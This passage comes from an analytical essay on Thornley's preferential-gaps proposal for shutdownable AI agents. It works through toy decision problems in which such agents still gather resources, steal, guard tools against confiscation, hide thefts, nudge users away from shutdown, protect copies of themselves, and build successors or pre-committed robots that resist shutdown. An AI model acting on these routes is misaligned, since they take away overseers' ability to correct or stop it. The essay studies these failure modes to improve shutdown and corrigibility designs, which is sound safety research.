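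- Survival part: the sum of [P(n | gather) − P(n | work)] × U(gather, n)

The maximiser's whole gain is the sum of a performance part and a survival part. In the example, the performance part is 0.5d − 1 and the survival part is 0.8 + 0.4d.

| Extra output d | Performance part | Survival part | Whole gain | Maximiser | Neutral+ agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | works | works |
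| 1 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | gathers | works |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | gathers | gathers |

A length gap removes the survival part of the incentive to gather resources. It also replaces the real odds in the performance part with weights the developers chose, though here the equal weights match the odds the agent would face if it worked. When d is 1, only the survival part favours gathering, so the neutral+ agent stops gathering. When d is 3, the survival part makes up four-fifths of the maximiser's incentive, but the neutral+ agent still gathers without it.

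(One could draw the line between the parts differently. The 0.4d in the survival part is there because a long life is worth more to an agent with better equipment, so it owes something to both. A length gap removes it in any case.)

These figures also depend on Neutrality+ rather than on Neutrality alone. In an earlier post, Thornley suggested completing the proposal differently. The agent would first rule out *dominated* options, the ones that Neutrality forbids, and then maximise ordinary expected utility among the rest. Under that rule, gathering is ruled out as long as d is 1 or less, because working is then at least as good in a long life and better in a short one. Once d passes 1, gathering is allowed, the agent uses the real odds, and the survival part returns in full. So the agent gathers at 1.1, whereas a neutral+ agent with equal weights would not gather until d reaches 2, which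 makes Neutrality+ the better rule for anyone who wants the gaps to restrain gathering.

### What the agent ignores when gathering is risky

In the example, gathering makes a long life more likely. But it could easily make a long life less likely, since people who notice an agent collecting money or server access may well switch it off. In that case, the maximiser's threshold rises, while the neutral+ agent's stays the same.

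| Chance of early shutdown after gathering | Maximiser gathers if d exceeds | Neutral+ agent gathers if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 0.5 (the same as after working) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 |

If gathering leads to shutdown nine times in ten, a maximiser takes the risk only for an enormous return, while the neutral+ agent takes it for any return above 2. Because the neutral+ agent is indifferent to living longer, it is more restrained than the maximiser in the first row but less restrained in the last. The threat of an earlier shutdown doesn't deter it from gathering resources, just as it doesn't deter it from breaking the law.

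Something similar happens when shutdown is close for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent has only a 5% chance of reaching the second timestep, whatever it does. A maximiser would then gather only if d exceeded 20, because it would probably never get to use what it gathered. The neutral+ agent still gathers whenever d exceeds 2. Thornley criticises rival proposals by Armstrong and Holtman because their agents invest even when they are extremely likely to shut down before they can benefit from the investment. His own agents have a milder form of the same fault. Developers can decide in advance how much weight each length gets, but the agent won't revise those weights when it learns that it is about to be replaced.

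Gathering attempts that are unlikely to succeed raise a further problem. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in four, adding 4 units of output if it succeeds and none if it fails. The agent has a 90% chance of a long life after a success, but only a 10% chance after a failure, because someone has usually noticed. On average the attempt adds only 1 unit, which is below the neutral+ agent's threshold of 2, so one might expect the agent to work instead of gathering.

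But the agent judges gathering by how it turns out in a long life, and most long lives that follow an attempt are ones in which the attempt succeeded. The chance of success followed by a long life is 0.225, and the chance of failure followed by a long life is 0.075. Given a long life, the odds are therefore three to one that the attempt succeeded, and the expected extra output is 3. Gathering scores 5 and working scores 4, so the agent makes the attempt. A maximiser would work instead, because it averages 1.5 from gathering and 2 from working.

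Thornley discusses this mechanism in connection with resisting shutdown, where an agent may treat its survival as evidence that it was powerful all along. He expects the effect to matter less as agents get better at estimating their own power and how people will respond. That is a fair reply about resisting shutdown, but it is less reassuring about gathering resources, because an agent can know itself very well and still be unsure whether a particular investment, or a particular raid on someone else's servers, will succeed.

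### Longer lives

With only two timesteps, an agent has one chance to benefit from the resources it gathers, but real agents may have thousands of timesteps. Thornley's earlier post has a version of the investment example with no fixed end. *Spend* gives the agent 1 unit at the first timestep and nothing afterwards, while *Invest* gives it nothing at first and 10 units at every later timestep for as long as the agent lasts. He uses this case to show that his agents needn't be short-sighted.

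To see how the length of the horizon matters, let the agent's life have N possible lengths, from 1 timestep to N, all weighted equally. Gathering costs c at the first timestep and returns r at each later one. In a life of length n, the agent's net gain from gathering is r(n − 1) − c. Adding this up over all N lengths and dividing by N gives r(N − 1)/2 − c, so the agent gathers when

r(N − 1)/2 > c.

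Thornley's Invest, with a cost of 1 and a return of 10, passes this test even if there are just two possible lengths. With a hundred possible lengths, a return of slightly more than 2% of the cost per timestep is enough. If a timestep is an hour and the longest life the agent considers is a year, the required return drops to about 1/4,400 of the cost per timestep. Almost anything that helps the agent with its work will return more than that. At that threshold, the resources that a maximiser would take and a neutral+ agent would leave are mostly those whose only use is to delay shutdown.

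The timing is also a worry, because the agent gathers resources early, when the people supervising it have had the least time to learn what it is like. As the agent gets older, fewer lengths remain possible, and it has less time to recover its costs. After k timesteps the condition becomes r(N − k − 1)/2 > c. For example, an agent with a hundred possible lengths that can buy machines costing 10 units each and returning 1 unit per timestep will buy them from the start and stop after 79 timesteps.

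These sums apply when each machine returns a fixed amount. The problem is worse when resources help the agent get more resources. Suppose an agent starts with one machine, and at each timestep can either make one unit per machine or double the number of machines. There are ten possible lengths, weighted equally. If the agent never doubles, its score is 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55. If it spends the first seven timesteps doubling, it makes nothing in the seven shortest lives, but it has 128 machines for whatever time is left. It then makes 128, 256 and 384 units in the three longest lives, for a score of 768. Doubling for eight timesteps gives the same score, and no other plan does better.

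An agent that was certain of living for all ten timesteps would double eight or nine times. So the neutral+ agent behaves almost as though its shutdown were impossible, even though seven of its ten possible lives end before it has made any paperclips. In practice, nothing keeps doubling for long, because machines need space and power, which usually belong to someone. Still, an agent goes from having few resources to having many early in such growth, and length gaps do little to slow that early growth.

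### Can developers weight the lengths to discourage gathering?

Developers can choose how much each length counts, as the last section explained, and could use this to make an agent less inclined to gather resources, though Thornley doesn't propose it. If the short life in the two-step example has a weight of 1 and the long life a weight of w, working scores 1 + 3w and gathering scores (2 + d)w, so the agent gathers only if d exceeds 1 + 1/w.

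With equal weights, the threshold is 2, as before. If the long life counts a ninth as much as the short one, the threshold rises to 10. If it counts nine times as much, the threshold falls to about 1.1. No choice of weights can bring the threshold down to 1 or below, because gathering is dominated at those values.

If the investment in Exploit or Invest pays R dollars instead of three, the same weights give Exploit a score of 1 + w and Invest a score of Rw. The agent therefore invests only if R exceeds 1 + 1/w, which is the same threshold as in the previous case. In both cases, the agent gives up one unit in a short life to gain something in a long one. The weights affect only how it trades one life against the other, so they can't make it reluctant to acquire computing power for itself while leaving it willing to put its user's money in a savings account.

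| Weight on the long life (w) | Threshold for d and for R | What the agent does in Exploit or Invest |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | about 1.01 | invests |
| 1 | 2 | invests |
| 1/9 | 10 | exploits |

The weights in the first row match the real odds in Thornley's example, where the agent has a 99% chance of reaching the second timestep. They serve the user best but restrain the agent least. In the last row, the agent turns down $3 tomorrow for $1 today, which costs its user $1.97 on average, since investing would have brought in an average of $2.97. It would also turn down $9.90 tomorrow, which would cost the user much more. Even with equal weights, the agent loses its user money by refusing an investment that would return $1.90 on the dollar and is almost certain to pay off.

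Thornley's argument that neutral+ agents would be useful depends on weights near the top of this table. He says these agents can pursue goals effectively if developers set a low probability of early shutdown, but developers would have to set a high one to discourage resource gathering.

The same conflict appears with more than two lengths. For a resource that takes c to gather and returns r at each later timestep, the condition for gathering becomes r(m − 1) > c, where m is the weighted average length of the agent's life. If each length counts for half as much as the one before it, with no upper limit on length, then m is 2 timesteps, and the agent gathers only resources that return more at every later timestep than they took to gather. That would stop a great deal of gathering, but it would also stop the agent from spending a day preparing for a week's work.

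Weights like these suit an agent that books restaurant tables. It has little need to invest, so its developers would lose little by making it care mostly about the next few minutes. They suit an agent that runs a research programme less well, because it needs to build tools, and that agent is also likely to be more capable. If resources can compound, even steeply falling weights may not stop the agent from gathering them. When the agent can double its resources at each timestep and each length counts half as much as the one before, the growth cancels the weighting, and longer lives count as much in its plans as shorter ones.

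### Does dangerous gathering mostly serve survival?

The resource gathering that length gaps leave in place might matter less than it seems if the gathering people fear most is a way of avoiding shutdown. A task usually needs a limited amount of equipment, but an agent that wants to be certain nobody can switch it off has no obvious stopping point, since anyone with access to its hardware is a possible threat. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says that the argument from shutdown avoidance would support the most catastrophic predictions if agents regarded completely disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. An agent with length gaps would not have that motive. If that is how a catastrophe would happen, the gaps would remove most of the danger, and the ordinary resource gathering that remained would hardly matter.

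This seems right for agents whose goals are easy to satisfy. If an agent already has everything it can use, more resources would return nothing at any later timestep, so r is zero and the agent won't give up anything to get them, however long it may live. Few goals are so easy to satisfy. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips can always use more equipment to count them again, though with diminishing benefit. If extra resources could never add more than some amount B to what the agent achieves in a life, a neutral+ agent will never give up more than B to get them. It may still take resources it can get by giving up almost nothing, including ones that belong to somebody else.

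The view fails for agents with open-ended goals. Tarsney explains why with a formal account that treats survival and resources as separate routes to power, which he measures by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. Survival normally widens that range, because a destroyed agent is left with one lottery, which it could probably have had anyway by staying alive and doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power can widen the range "in every direction", so that the agent does better whatever its goals. When they do, Tarsney proves, an agent with randomly generated goals is practically certain to choose the wider range, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

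Tarsney's proof concerns agents that maximise expected utility, but it extends to neutral+ agents when gathering resources doesn't affect how long they live. In that case, the odds of each lifespan are the same for every option, and a neutral+ agent ranks its options exactly as some expected-utility maximiser would. It will therefore give something up to get resources that are useful whatever its goals are, even though they don't help it survive. Tarsney warns that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to suppose that any resource is useful for every goal. It takes much less to suppose that a resource is useful for the usual example goals, such as making money or paperclips.

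The limited evidence from existing systems, mainly the *Instrumental Choices* experiments, also suggests that the achievement reason matters more. Training with length gaps doesn't seem to make agents gather less within a life of a given length. Cullen and colleagues' agents still collected nearly all the coins they could at each length, though coins were their goal and not a means to it.

Another difficulty with the view is that "survival" covers more than avoiding shutdown. Thornley counts only the receipt of a particular signal as shutdown, so his agents still protect themselves in other ways. In his example, a robot at a roadside can cross at once, with an even chance of 4 units of utility or nothing, or wait for a gap in the traffic and be certain of 3. The robot waits when the signal is due at the same time either way.

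An agent can reason in the same way about equipment. If the greenhouse controller wants its spare power supply in case of an ordinary power cut, a length gap doesn't reduce this motive, because a power cut isn't a shutdown signal. The plants would freeze but the agent's life would be the same length, so the agent still prefers to prevent it. It has similar reasons to guard against thieves, competitors and other AI agents.

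A second commenter under Thornley's earlier post thought it irrational for an agent not to care about shutdown "while still caring about every other obstacle" to its goals. Whether or not this is irrational, the description is accurate, and each of those other obstacles could give the agent a reason to gather resources. So length gaps remove only the gathering meant to change when the shutdown signal comes, which is just part of the gathering one would naturally attribute to survival.

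Developers could widen the definition of shutdown to include any time an operator deliberately cuts the power. The controller would then have no reason to protect itself against its operators, but it would still have a reason to protect itself against storms. A battery bought for that purpose would also keep it running when an operator cuts the power.

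## When gathered resources make shutdown or correction harder

People might tolerate an agent that gathers resources if they could always switch it off and take the resources back. Thornley defends his proposal similarly, accepting that neutral agents will be reckless in some ways but arguing that people can shut them down and retrain them until the recklessness does little harm. This is a good argument when the harm is slow and reversible, but a weaker one when the harm is quick. It also doesn't cover cases in which people want to correct an agent without shutting it down.

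### Why the threat of shutdown doesn't deter theft

In Thornley's example Work or Steal, an agent cares only about how much money is in its user's bank account. It can earn $1 by working or get $2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance that people shut it down before the second timestep from 1% to 99%. If it reaches the second timestep, it adds another $100 whether it worked or stole.

| Action | Total in a short life | Total in a long life | Chance of early shutdown | Average total |
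|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 0.01 | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 0.99 | $3 |

Stealing costs the user $97 on average, because the agent almost always shuts down before it can make the $100. But if we compare only outcomes in which the agent shuts down at the same time, whether early or late, stealing leaves the user a dollar richer, so a neutral agent always steals.

In his earlier post, Thornley argues that any shutdownable agent with such simple goals must behave like this. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down. It can concentrate on earning and make $2, or make $1 and spend the rest of its effort disabling the shutdown button. If the odds also match those in Work or Steal, an agent that considers only amounts and odds has to treat the two situations alike. So if it leaves the button alone, it must also steal.

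An agent that does neither has to care about something besides money, and Thornley proposes retraining it to do so. After the theft, people shut the agent down and train it to dislike breaking the law. Stealing is now worth 0 to it at the first timestep instead of 2, so the agent works, because working is better at both lengths. People can correct the next fault they find in the same way. Writers on AI safety often worry that developers must get an agent's goals right on the "first critical try", because a misaligned agent won't allow a second. Under Thornley's proposal, developers only have to get POST right the first time.

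He adds that any method short of perfect alignment will produce agents that sometimes do things people dislike. The worst outcome is an agent that does such things and then won't let anyone stop it. A neutral agent lets people stop it, and it won't give up anything to hide what it has done if hiding would only delay its shutdown.

### Harm that comes before the shutdown

Two dollars is easy to pay back. But if the agent took over computers that a hospital was using, or copied private records that someone then published, shutting it down would prevent further damage without undoing what had already happened. Retraining removes a fault only after people have seen it, so people have to live with the damage from at least the first instance.

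If a developer runs a thousand copies of an agent and they all meet the same opportunity on the same day, there could be a thousand thefts before anyone retrains the agent. People also have to notice the fault before they can correct it, and noticing took OpenAI months in some of the incidents that Forlini reported.

Thornley's proposal may still be better than the alternative. A misaligned maximiser might behave well while people could punish it and do its worst once they no longer could. A neutral agent has no reason to wait, so its faults are likely to show earlier, when it can do less damage. This is an advantage if the first offence is small, but less of one if the agent has been investing from early on, because it may then have a great many machines by the time it does something that alarms people.

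The claim that neutral agents won't pay to hide their misconduct also needs a qualification, because they may have reasons to hide it other than avoiding shutdown. Suppose (this is not one of Thornley's cases) that the bank reverses half of all the thefts it can see, whatever happens to the agent. Stealing $2 openly then brings in $1 on average. If the agent can spend 50 cents to make the theft invisible, it keeps $1.50 whether it is shut down early or late, so it hides the theft. It does this to keep the money, but hiding the theft also makes its operators less likely to find out.

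A neutral agent with nothing to hide may still have no reason to report a problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a stricter standard called *shutdown instructability*, which Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023. Among other things, the agent must ensure that people issue a shutdown command whenever the expected utility of continuing is negative. A neutral agent can fail this test by keeping quiet. Thorstad's statement of the shutdown problem doesn't forbid an agent from encouraging its own shutdown, because that might be desirable when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

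### Interference short of shutdown

People who are unhappy about what an agent has gathered often want to leave it running, but they may want to cut its budget, cancel a password or take back a server. Length gaps don't affect how the agent responds to these changes, because it runs for the same length of time whether or not it resists them.

In Thornley's Cross or Wait case, a neutral robot at the roadside gives up a timestep's work to avoid a collision, as any maximiser would, because the shutdown signal will come at the same time whatever it does. The same reasoning applies if the signal never comes, because Thornley treats "never" as one more possible length of time before shutdown.

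He offers the example as reassurance that neutral robots will look after themselves. But the reasoning would be the same if the obstacle were a person. In a made-up case with the same structure, shutdown comes after the second timestep whatever happens. After the first, there is a 50% chance that people will try to confiscate the agent's tools, without which it can make nothing. The agent can make 1 unit in the first timestep and leave the tools unguarded, or make nothing and spend the time ensuring that nobody can take them. If it still has its tools in the second timestep, it makes 4 units.

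| Action | Total if people try to confiscate | Total if they don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the tools | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 4 |
| Leave them unguarded | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 |

The agent guards its tools. Only one length of life is possible, so a neutral agent behaves just as it would without the gaps.

More generally, if guarding the tools uses c units, the tools would produce v units, and the chance of confiscation is q, the agent guards them when qv > c. In the example, it guards them when the chance of confiscation is above 25%. If it had ten times as many tools and they produced 40 units, it would guard them when the chance was above 2.5%. Extra resources may also let guarding take fewer units. So the more an agent has gathered, the more readily it will resist losing any of it, and some of its precautions will also make it harder to shut down. For example, a lock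 that keeps people away from the tools may also keep them away from the shutdown button.

The case turns on the difference between making agents corrigible and making them accept shutdown, two aims that are easy to confuse. Thorstad explains that Soares and colleagues originally wanted *corrigible* agents, which would tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off. Such agents would also avoid deceiving their programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct them. Thornley aims only at shutdown, so an agent can fully meet his aim and still fight for control of servers.

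Thornley has answered a similar worry, about an agent that secretly prepares to fight off people who get in its way. He argues that secrecy helps a neutral agent only if acting openly would lead people to fight it without shutting it down. He thinks this is unlikely, because people who didn't like what the agent was doing would probably shut it down.

Whether this helps depends on what people do when they don't shut the agent down. Suppose that when people see the unguarded tools, they shut the agent down before the second timestep 90% of the time, confiscate the tools 8% of the time, and do nothing 2% of the time. A neutral+ agent judges its options separately for each length of life, and people confiscate the tools in four out of five long lives where the agent leaves them unguarded. Leaving the tools unguarded is therefore worth 1 in a short life and 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 in a long one, or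 2.8 in all with equal weights. Guarding them is worth 0 in a short life and 4 in a long one, or 4 in all, so the agent guards them.

If people instead did nothing 8% of the time and confiscated the tools 2% of the time, leaving the tools unguarded would score 1 + 4.2 = 5.2, and the agent wouldn't guard them. Thornley's reply works only if people nearly always either shut the agent down or leave it alone. But operators of a useful agent have good reasons to try something milder than shutdown first.

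### Counting every intervention as the end of a life

Developers could respond by widening the definition of length so that an agent's trajectory ends whenever people intervene, for example by confiscating something or changing its instructions. In the original confiscation example, the agent would then have a short life if it lost the tools after the first timestep and a long life if it kept them. Assume that guarding the tools makes confiscation unlikely but not impossible. Leaving them unguarded gives 1 unit in a short life and 5 in a long one, while guarding them gives 0 and 4. Leaving them unguarded is better at both lengths, so the neutral agent no longer guards them.

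A drawback of the wider definition is that the threat of losing access no longer deters the agent. In Work or Steal, suppose the penalty for theft is losing access to the bank account rather than shutdown, with the same odds as before. Under the original definition, both options now give the same length of life. Working is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = $100 and stealing is worth 2 + 0.01 × 100 = $3, so the agent works. Under the wider definition, losing access ends the trajectory, so the agent ignores how likely that is and steals.

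An agent that won't give up anything to prevent an intervention won't be deterred by the threat of it, at least if the agent cares only about what it produces. Developers can choose which interventions to treat as endings, but for each one they must give up either a penalty that works or an intervention the agent won't resist. Avoiding resistance is probably more important when the agent has badly wrong goals, while penalties may be more useful when its goals are roughly right but it sometimes cuts corners.

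Developers also have to decide whether the agent should care about what it achieves after an intervention. If it doesn't care, it has no reason to leave its work in a state that it could pick up again. For example, an agent that expected new instructions every evening would not spend Monday morning writing tidy notes for Tuesday unless developers gave it a separate reason to. If it does care, it has a reason to influence which interventions it faces, and the problem of the guarded tools returns.

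The wider definition would also be harder to apply. A shutdown signal can be one particular message, but people intervene in many ways, and an agent might not be sure whether a question or a price increase counts as an intervention. Agents may dispute even a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests agents by inserting a shutdown request into the record of a task, in six scenarios that resemble interruptions in real deployments. Agents that didn't comply sometimes said that the task took priority, or doubted that the request came from someone with authority. An agent trained with length gaps might similarly doubt that a message was really the shutdown signal, and treat the person sending it as another obstacle.

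### When preventing shutdown costs nothing

In all these cases, the neutral agent still won't give anything up merely to delay shutdown. But the argument that it won't resist shutdown at all also relies on the premise that resisting requires giving something up, and gathering resources can make that premise false.

In Thornley's Paperclip Factory, an agent that cares only about paperclips builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts it down. The agent uses all its resources to make paperclips and none to block the button, so no alternative is better for it at any trajectory length, and Neutrality doesn't require it to build elsewhere.

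Thornley replies that this kind of resistance is accidental. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone. People can therefore set up several ways to shut the agent down, making it extremely unlikely that the agent would block them all by chance.

This safeguard works as long as the agent occupies only a small part of its world. Suppose there are three shutdown switches, placed independently, and the agent's factories cover a tenth of the possible switch sites. The chance that they cover all three switches is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the factories cover nine-tenths of the sites, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. An agent with an open-ended goal will keep building, so the safeguard gets weaker as the agent gathers more. People could put a switch somewhere the agent has no use for, but they would need to know which places the agent might later use.

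An agent can also delay shutdown by influencing people. In comments on Thornley's earlier post, a reader imagined an AI system that is superhuman at persuasion. Such a system might find two ways to finish a sentence that serve its goal equally well, one of which leaves the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley replied that the agent would lack a preference between the two and choose at random, so even with many such opportunities it wouldn't reliably delay its shutdown.

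That reply covers exact ties, but gathering resources tends to break them. If the wording that makes the user reluctant to press the button also makes them a little more generous with money, the agent has a reason to choose that wording every time. In a comment on the same post, Greenblatt argued that avoiding shutdown is a natural side effect of tricking, manipulating or hiding things from people, and that such actions will often look good to the agent for some possible lifespan. He doubted that "incidental" was the right word for this. The agent may not be acting to survive, but adding more switches doesn't help much if the people who control them no longer want to use them.

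### Success as evidence of power

An agent may also resist shutdown because of what it would learn from succeeding. In Evidence of Power, Thornley again considers the agent that gives up a paperclip to make a longer life more likely. This time, if the agent resists and survives, it takes this as a sign that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2.

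| Action | Total in a short life | Total in a long life | Chance of a long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Resist with many resources | 0 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Resist with few resources | 0 | 11 | 0.1001 |

If the agent's only options are to allow shutdown or to resist with many resources, neither option is at least as good as the other at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice and the agent might resist. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent would certainly resist, because resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4.

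Thornley's most interesting reply is in the last row of the table. If surviving after strong resistance is a sign of power, surviving after weak resistance is a stronger sign. The agent therefore expects 11 paperclips in a long life after resisting with few resources, and prefers this to resisting with many. It still resists shutdown, but so weakly that its chance of a long life rises only from 10% to 10.01% and people would barely notice.

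Thornley also expects agents to get evidence that favors allowing shutdown. An agent that allows shutdown and is left running learns that people may be willing to let it pursue its goals. He thinks this will usually matter more than evidence about agents' own power, because they will be less certain about what people will do. No matter how certain agents become about both, resisting will always use some resources, which gives them a reason to allow shutdown.

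The argument's weak point is its assumption that a feeble effort has almost no chance of success. That is reasonable for an agent with few resources of its own, but an agent that already controls thousands of machines might greatly raise its chance of survival with a few minutes of effort on one of them, which could still count as using "few resources". A neutral agent makes the smallest effort that will serve its purpose, so the protection this gives people depends on what the agent's smallest efforts can achieve.

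### Agents that build other agents

New agents are among the most useful resources an agent could acquire. An agent might build some simply to make more paperclips, and the new agents might resist shutdown even if their maker doesn't.

Thornley replies that the easiest way to make a new agent is to copy the old one, and a perfect copy will have the same gaps. To make an agent with the same abilities but without the gaps, the original agent would probably have to set up some kind of training, and would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what the original wants. People would also find it easier to watch for one agent training another than for every possible form of resistance.

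These are reasons to think the problem is manageable, but they don't follow from preferential gaps. In a 2026 comment, Thornley said that POST alone gives no guarantees here, because an agent that satisfies it will build new agents if doing so looks good enough at each possible length of life. He added that it won't be worthwhile for the agent to build them secretly just to avoid shutdown, so people should usually be able to notice and step in.

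Greenblatt had earlier described a case in which the agent might accept a loss to keep its actions secret. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run can build a successor openly or in secret. If people find out, they will fight the successor and probably shut the agent down. Even if the agent considers only the cases in which it isn't shut down before it finishes building the successor, people may still fight a successor they know about, so the agent does better to keep it secret.

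Thornley replied to Greenblatt that if the agent acts openly and people don't shut it down, this suggests they are more cooperative than it had thought. Greenblatt found it very unclear why people would fail to act in such unlikely circumstances, and called his own example a worst case that might not be realistic. As in the confiscation example, the answer depends on how people who don't shut the agent down would mostly behave. The agent has a reason to hide its successor only if most of them would fight the successor rather than leave it alone.

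A successor can also keep running after the agent that made it has shut down. If that agent cares about paperclips produced after its own shutdown, preferential gaps give it no reason not to build a successor. In his earlier post, Thornley suggests that developers would need to train agents not to care about what happens after their own shutdown. An agent trained this way would value a successor that outlasted it no more than one that shut down at the same time as it did.

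Perfect copies raise a further difficulty, which Thornley's reply doesn't address. A copy with length gaps is neutral about its own shutdown, but another agent's shutdown doesn't change the length of the copy's life. Suppose an agent and its copy both care about the total number of paperclips they make. The copy's shutdown will come after the second timestep. There is a 50% chance that people will shut the original down after the first timestep, and otherwise it will make 4 more paperclips. The copy can make 1 paperclip now or spend the time protecting the original.

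Protecting the original gives 4 paperclips and not protecting it gives an average of 3, as in the confiscation example. So the copy protects the original, although the original would not have given up a paperclip to protect itself, and the original can protect the copy in the same way. Developers might avoid this by using a single signal that shuts down the whole group at once, or by training each agent to have gaps over the length of the others' lives as well as its own. Both remedies require developers to know which agents belong to the group, and agents that gather resources freely may keep adding to it.

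### Commitments made before the news arrives

Finally, an agent can get round the gaps by arranging in advance for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf. Soares and colleagues identified this problem in 2015 and called it *managing the news*. Thornley adapts one of their cases, in which an agent that makes money is about to learn the result of a coin toss.

Whatever the result of the toss, the agent will make $2 over its first two timesteps. If the news is bad, it will have a long life but make nothing more. If the news is good, it could make another $3, but it will probably shut down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the news is good.

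| Outcome | Total | Probability without the robot | Probability with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news, long life | $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good news, short life | $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good news, long life | $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In a short life, the agent makes $2 with or without the robot. In a long life, it makes an average of $2.50 without the robot, because only one in six long lives follows good news. With the robot, four in nine do, and the average rises to about $3.33. If the robot is free, it leaves the average for short lives unchanged and raises the average for long ones, so a neutral agent builds it. The agent doesn't care about having a long life, but it does care how good its long lives are, and the robot raises their average by adding more good ones.

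Thornley's first answer is that the agent has to commit itself in advance. Once it has heard the good news, resisting would only shift the odds between a short life and a long one, and the agent won't spend resources on that. Committing itself takes resources too. If the robot costs $1, building it lowers the agent's average to $1 in a short life and about $2.33 in a long one. With equal weights, building then scores 3.33 and not building scores 4.5, so the agent doesn't build the robot.

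When a commitment is cheap enough to be worth making, the agent will choose the cheapest kind, which Thornley expects to be easy to spot. In his example, building the robot covertly costs $1 and carries a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, while building it openly costs 50 cents and carries a 99% chance. The neutral agent builds it openly because doing so saves 50 cents and the agent ignores the difference in the odds.

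Even if the easiest commitment to make is a secret one, he expects it to be fairly harmless. An agent that wants its lives of each length to be good can do very well by committing to shut down at once unless the news is excellent. Most of its longer lives will then be excellent, and the agent would gain little by also committing to resist shutdown in them. Such an agent would be safe, but people might find it frustrating to work with.

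How much the robot's cost protects people depends on what the agent already has. In the coin-toss case, the robot adds about 83 cents to the agent's average earnings in a long life, but the agent bears its cost in both long and short lives. With equal weights on the two, the agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. An agent that has to build a robot from nothing will probably find that too expensive, but one that already owns a hundred robots for its ordinary work only has to give one of them an instruction. The agent would also pay more for the robot, up to about $4.17, if good news could bring another $30 instead of $3, and an agent that has gathered a great deal will more often face stakes of that size.

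## Gaps drawn over resources instead of length of life

Length gaps don't stop an agent from gathering resources, and an agent that has gathered a lot can resist correction more easily. Developers might therefore try drawing the gaps over resources instead. A *resource gap* is a preferential gap between outcomes in which the agent holds different amounts of resources.

### From lengths of life to contexts

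Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggested using preferential gaps for more than shutdown. They want general-purpose AI systems to behave like tools, which people use for different jobs at different times and don't influence what the next job will be. Giving a system a reward that depends on its *context*, such as the instruction it is currently following, would not ensure this, because a system that maximises its total reward will prefer contexts in which reward is easy to get. For example, it might talk its user into giving it easier instructions.

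Their alternative builds on Thornley's proposal. Each trajectory has a schedule that sets which contexts take effect and when. The system has complete preferences among trajectories with the same schedule, and preferential gaps between trajectories with different schedules. As a result, it tries to do well in each context but has no reliable tendency to bring about one schedule rather than another. They treat shutdown as a special case, in which the system moves to a context that never gives it any reward.

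Thornley agrees that conditions like POST might be useful wherever people want an agent to have preferences within contexts but not between them. He compares POST to the philosopher Ralf Bader's view in population ethics that one population can be better than another of the same size, but not better or worse than one of a different size.

One could treat the amount of resources an agent holds as its context. Neither paper does this, so the application below and its figures are not from published sources unless one is named.

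### The argument for any set of classes

Thornley's argument for Neutrality never relies on the classes being lengths of life. Take any way of sorting outcomes into classes, so that each outcome belongs to exactly one, and let X and Y be two options. Suppose that:

- the agent lacks a preference between any lottery confined to one class and any lottery confined to another;
- the agent satisfies the principle against costly shifts;
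- X and Y each leave some chance of exactly the same classes;
- X is at least as good as Y within every class, and better within at least one.

Then the agent always chooses X, no matter how much Y would change the odds of each class. The proof is the same as for lengths, except that each option is split by class rather than by length. Petersen's unpublished condition already has this general form.

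The third condition is as reasonable for resources as it is for length of life, because a competent agent can't be certain that nobody will ever give it a large budget, or that an attempt to get one will succeed. The fourth condition is the most likely to fail.

### An example using peak holdings

Suppose an agent lives equally long whatever it does, so length gaps have no effect. Its *peak holdings* are the most resources it holds at any time. They are low if they are at or below some limit, and high otherwise. The agent can keep still, working with what it has, or give up one unit of output to gather more.

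| Action | Output if peak holdings are low | Output if peak holdings are high | Chance that they are high | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep still | 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Gather | 2 | 7 | 0.9 | 6.5 |

An agent that does nothing has a 10% chance of high holdings, because someone may give it a large budget without being asked. High holdings add 5 units of output no matter how the agent gets them.

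A maximiser gathers, because 6.5 is more than 3.5, and so does an agent that has only length gaps. But a neutral agent with a resource gap keeps still, because keeping still makes one more unit in each class. It would do the same if high holdings added 5,000 units instead of 5. So in this example the resource gap removes the achievement reason for gathering, which length gaps leave in place.

Resource gaps couldn't replace length gaps, though. An agent with only a resource gap can still prefer a long life to a short one with the same peak holdings, so it may give up something it values to resist shutdown. Developers would have to sort outcomes by both length and holdings, which gives four classes in the simplest case. Neutrality would then determine the agent's choice in fewer cases, because one option would have to be at least as good as the other in all four classes.

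### When unrequested resources are worth less

The example assumes that resources the agent gets by luck are as useful as those it gathers, but they will often be less useful because they arrive later. Suppose they arrive halfway through the agent's life on average and add only 2.5 units. Keeping still then yields 5.5 when holdings are high, while gathering yields 7 as before. Keeping still is better in the low class and gathering is better in the high class, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, keeping still scores 3 + 5.5 = 8.5 and gathering scores 2 + 7 = 9, so the agent gathers.

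More generally, let gathering cost c units in either class. Let gathered resources add g units and unrequested ones add h. With equal weights, the agent gathers when

g − h > 2c.

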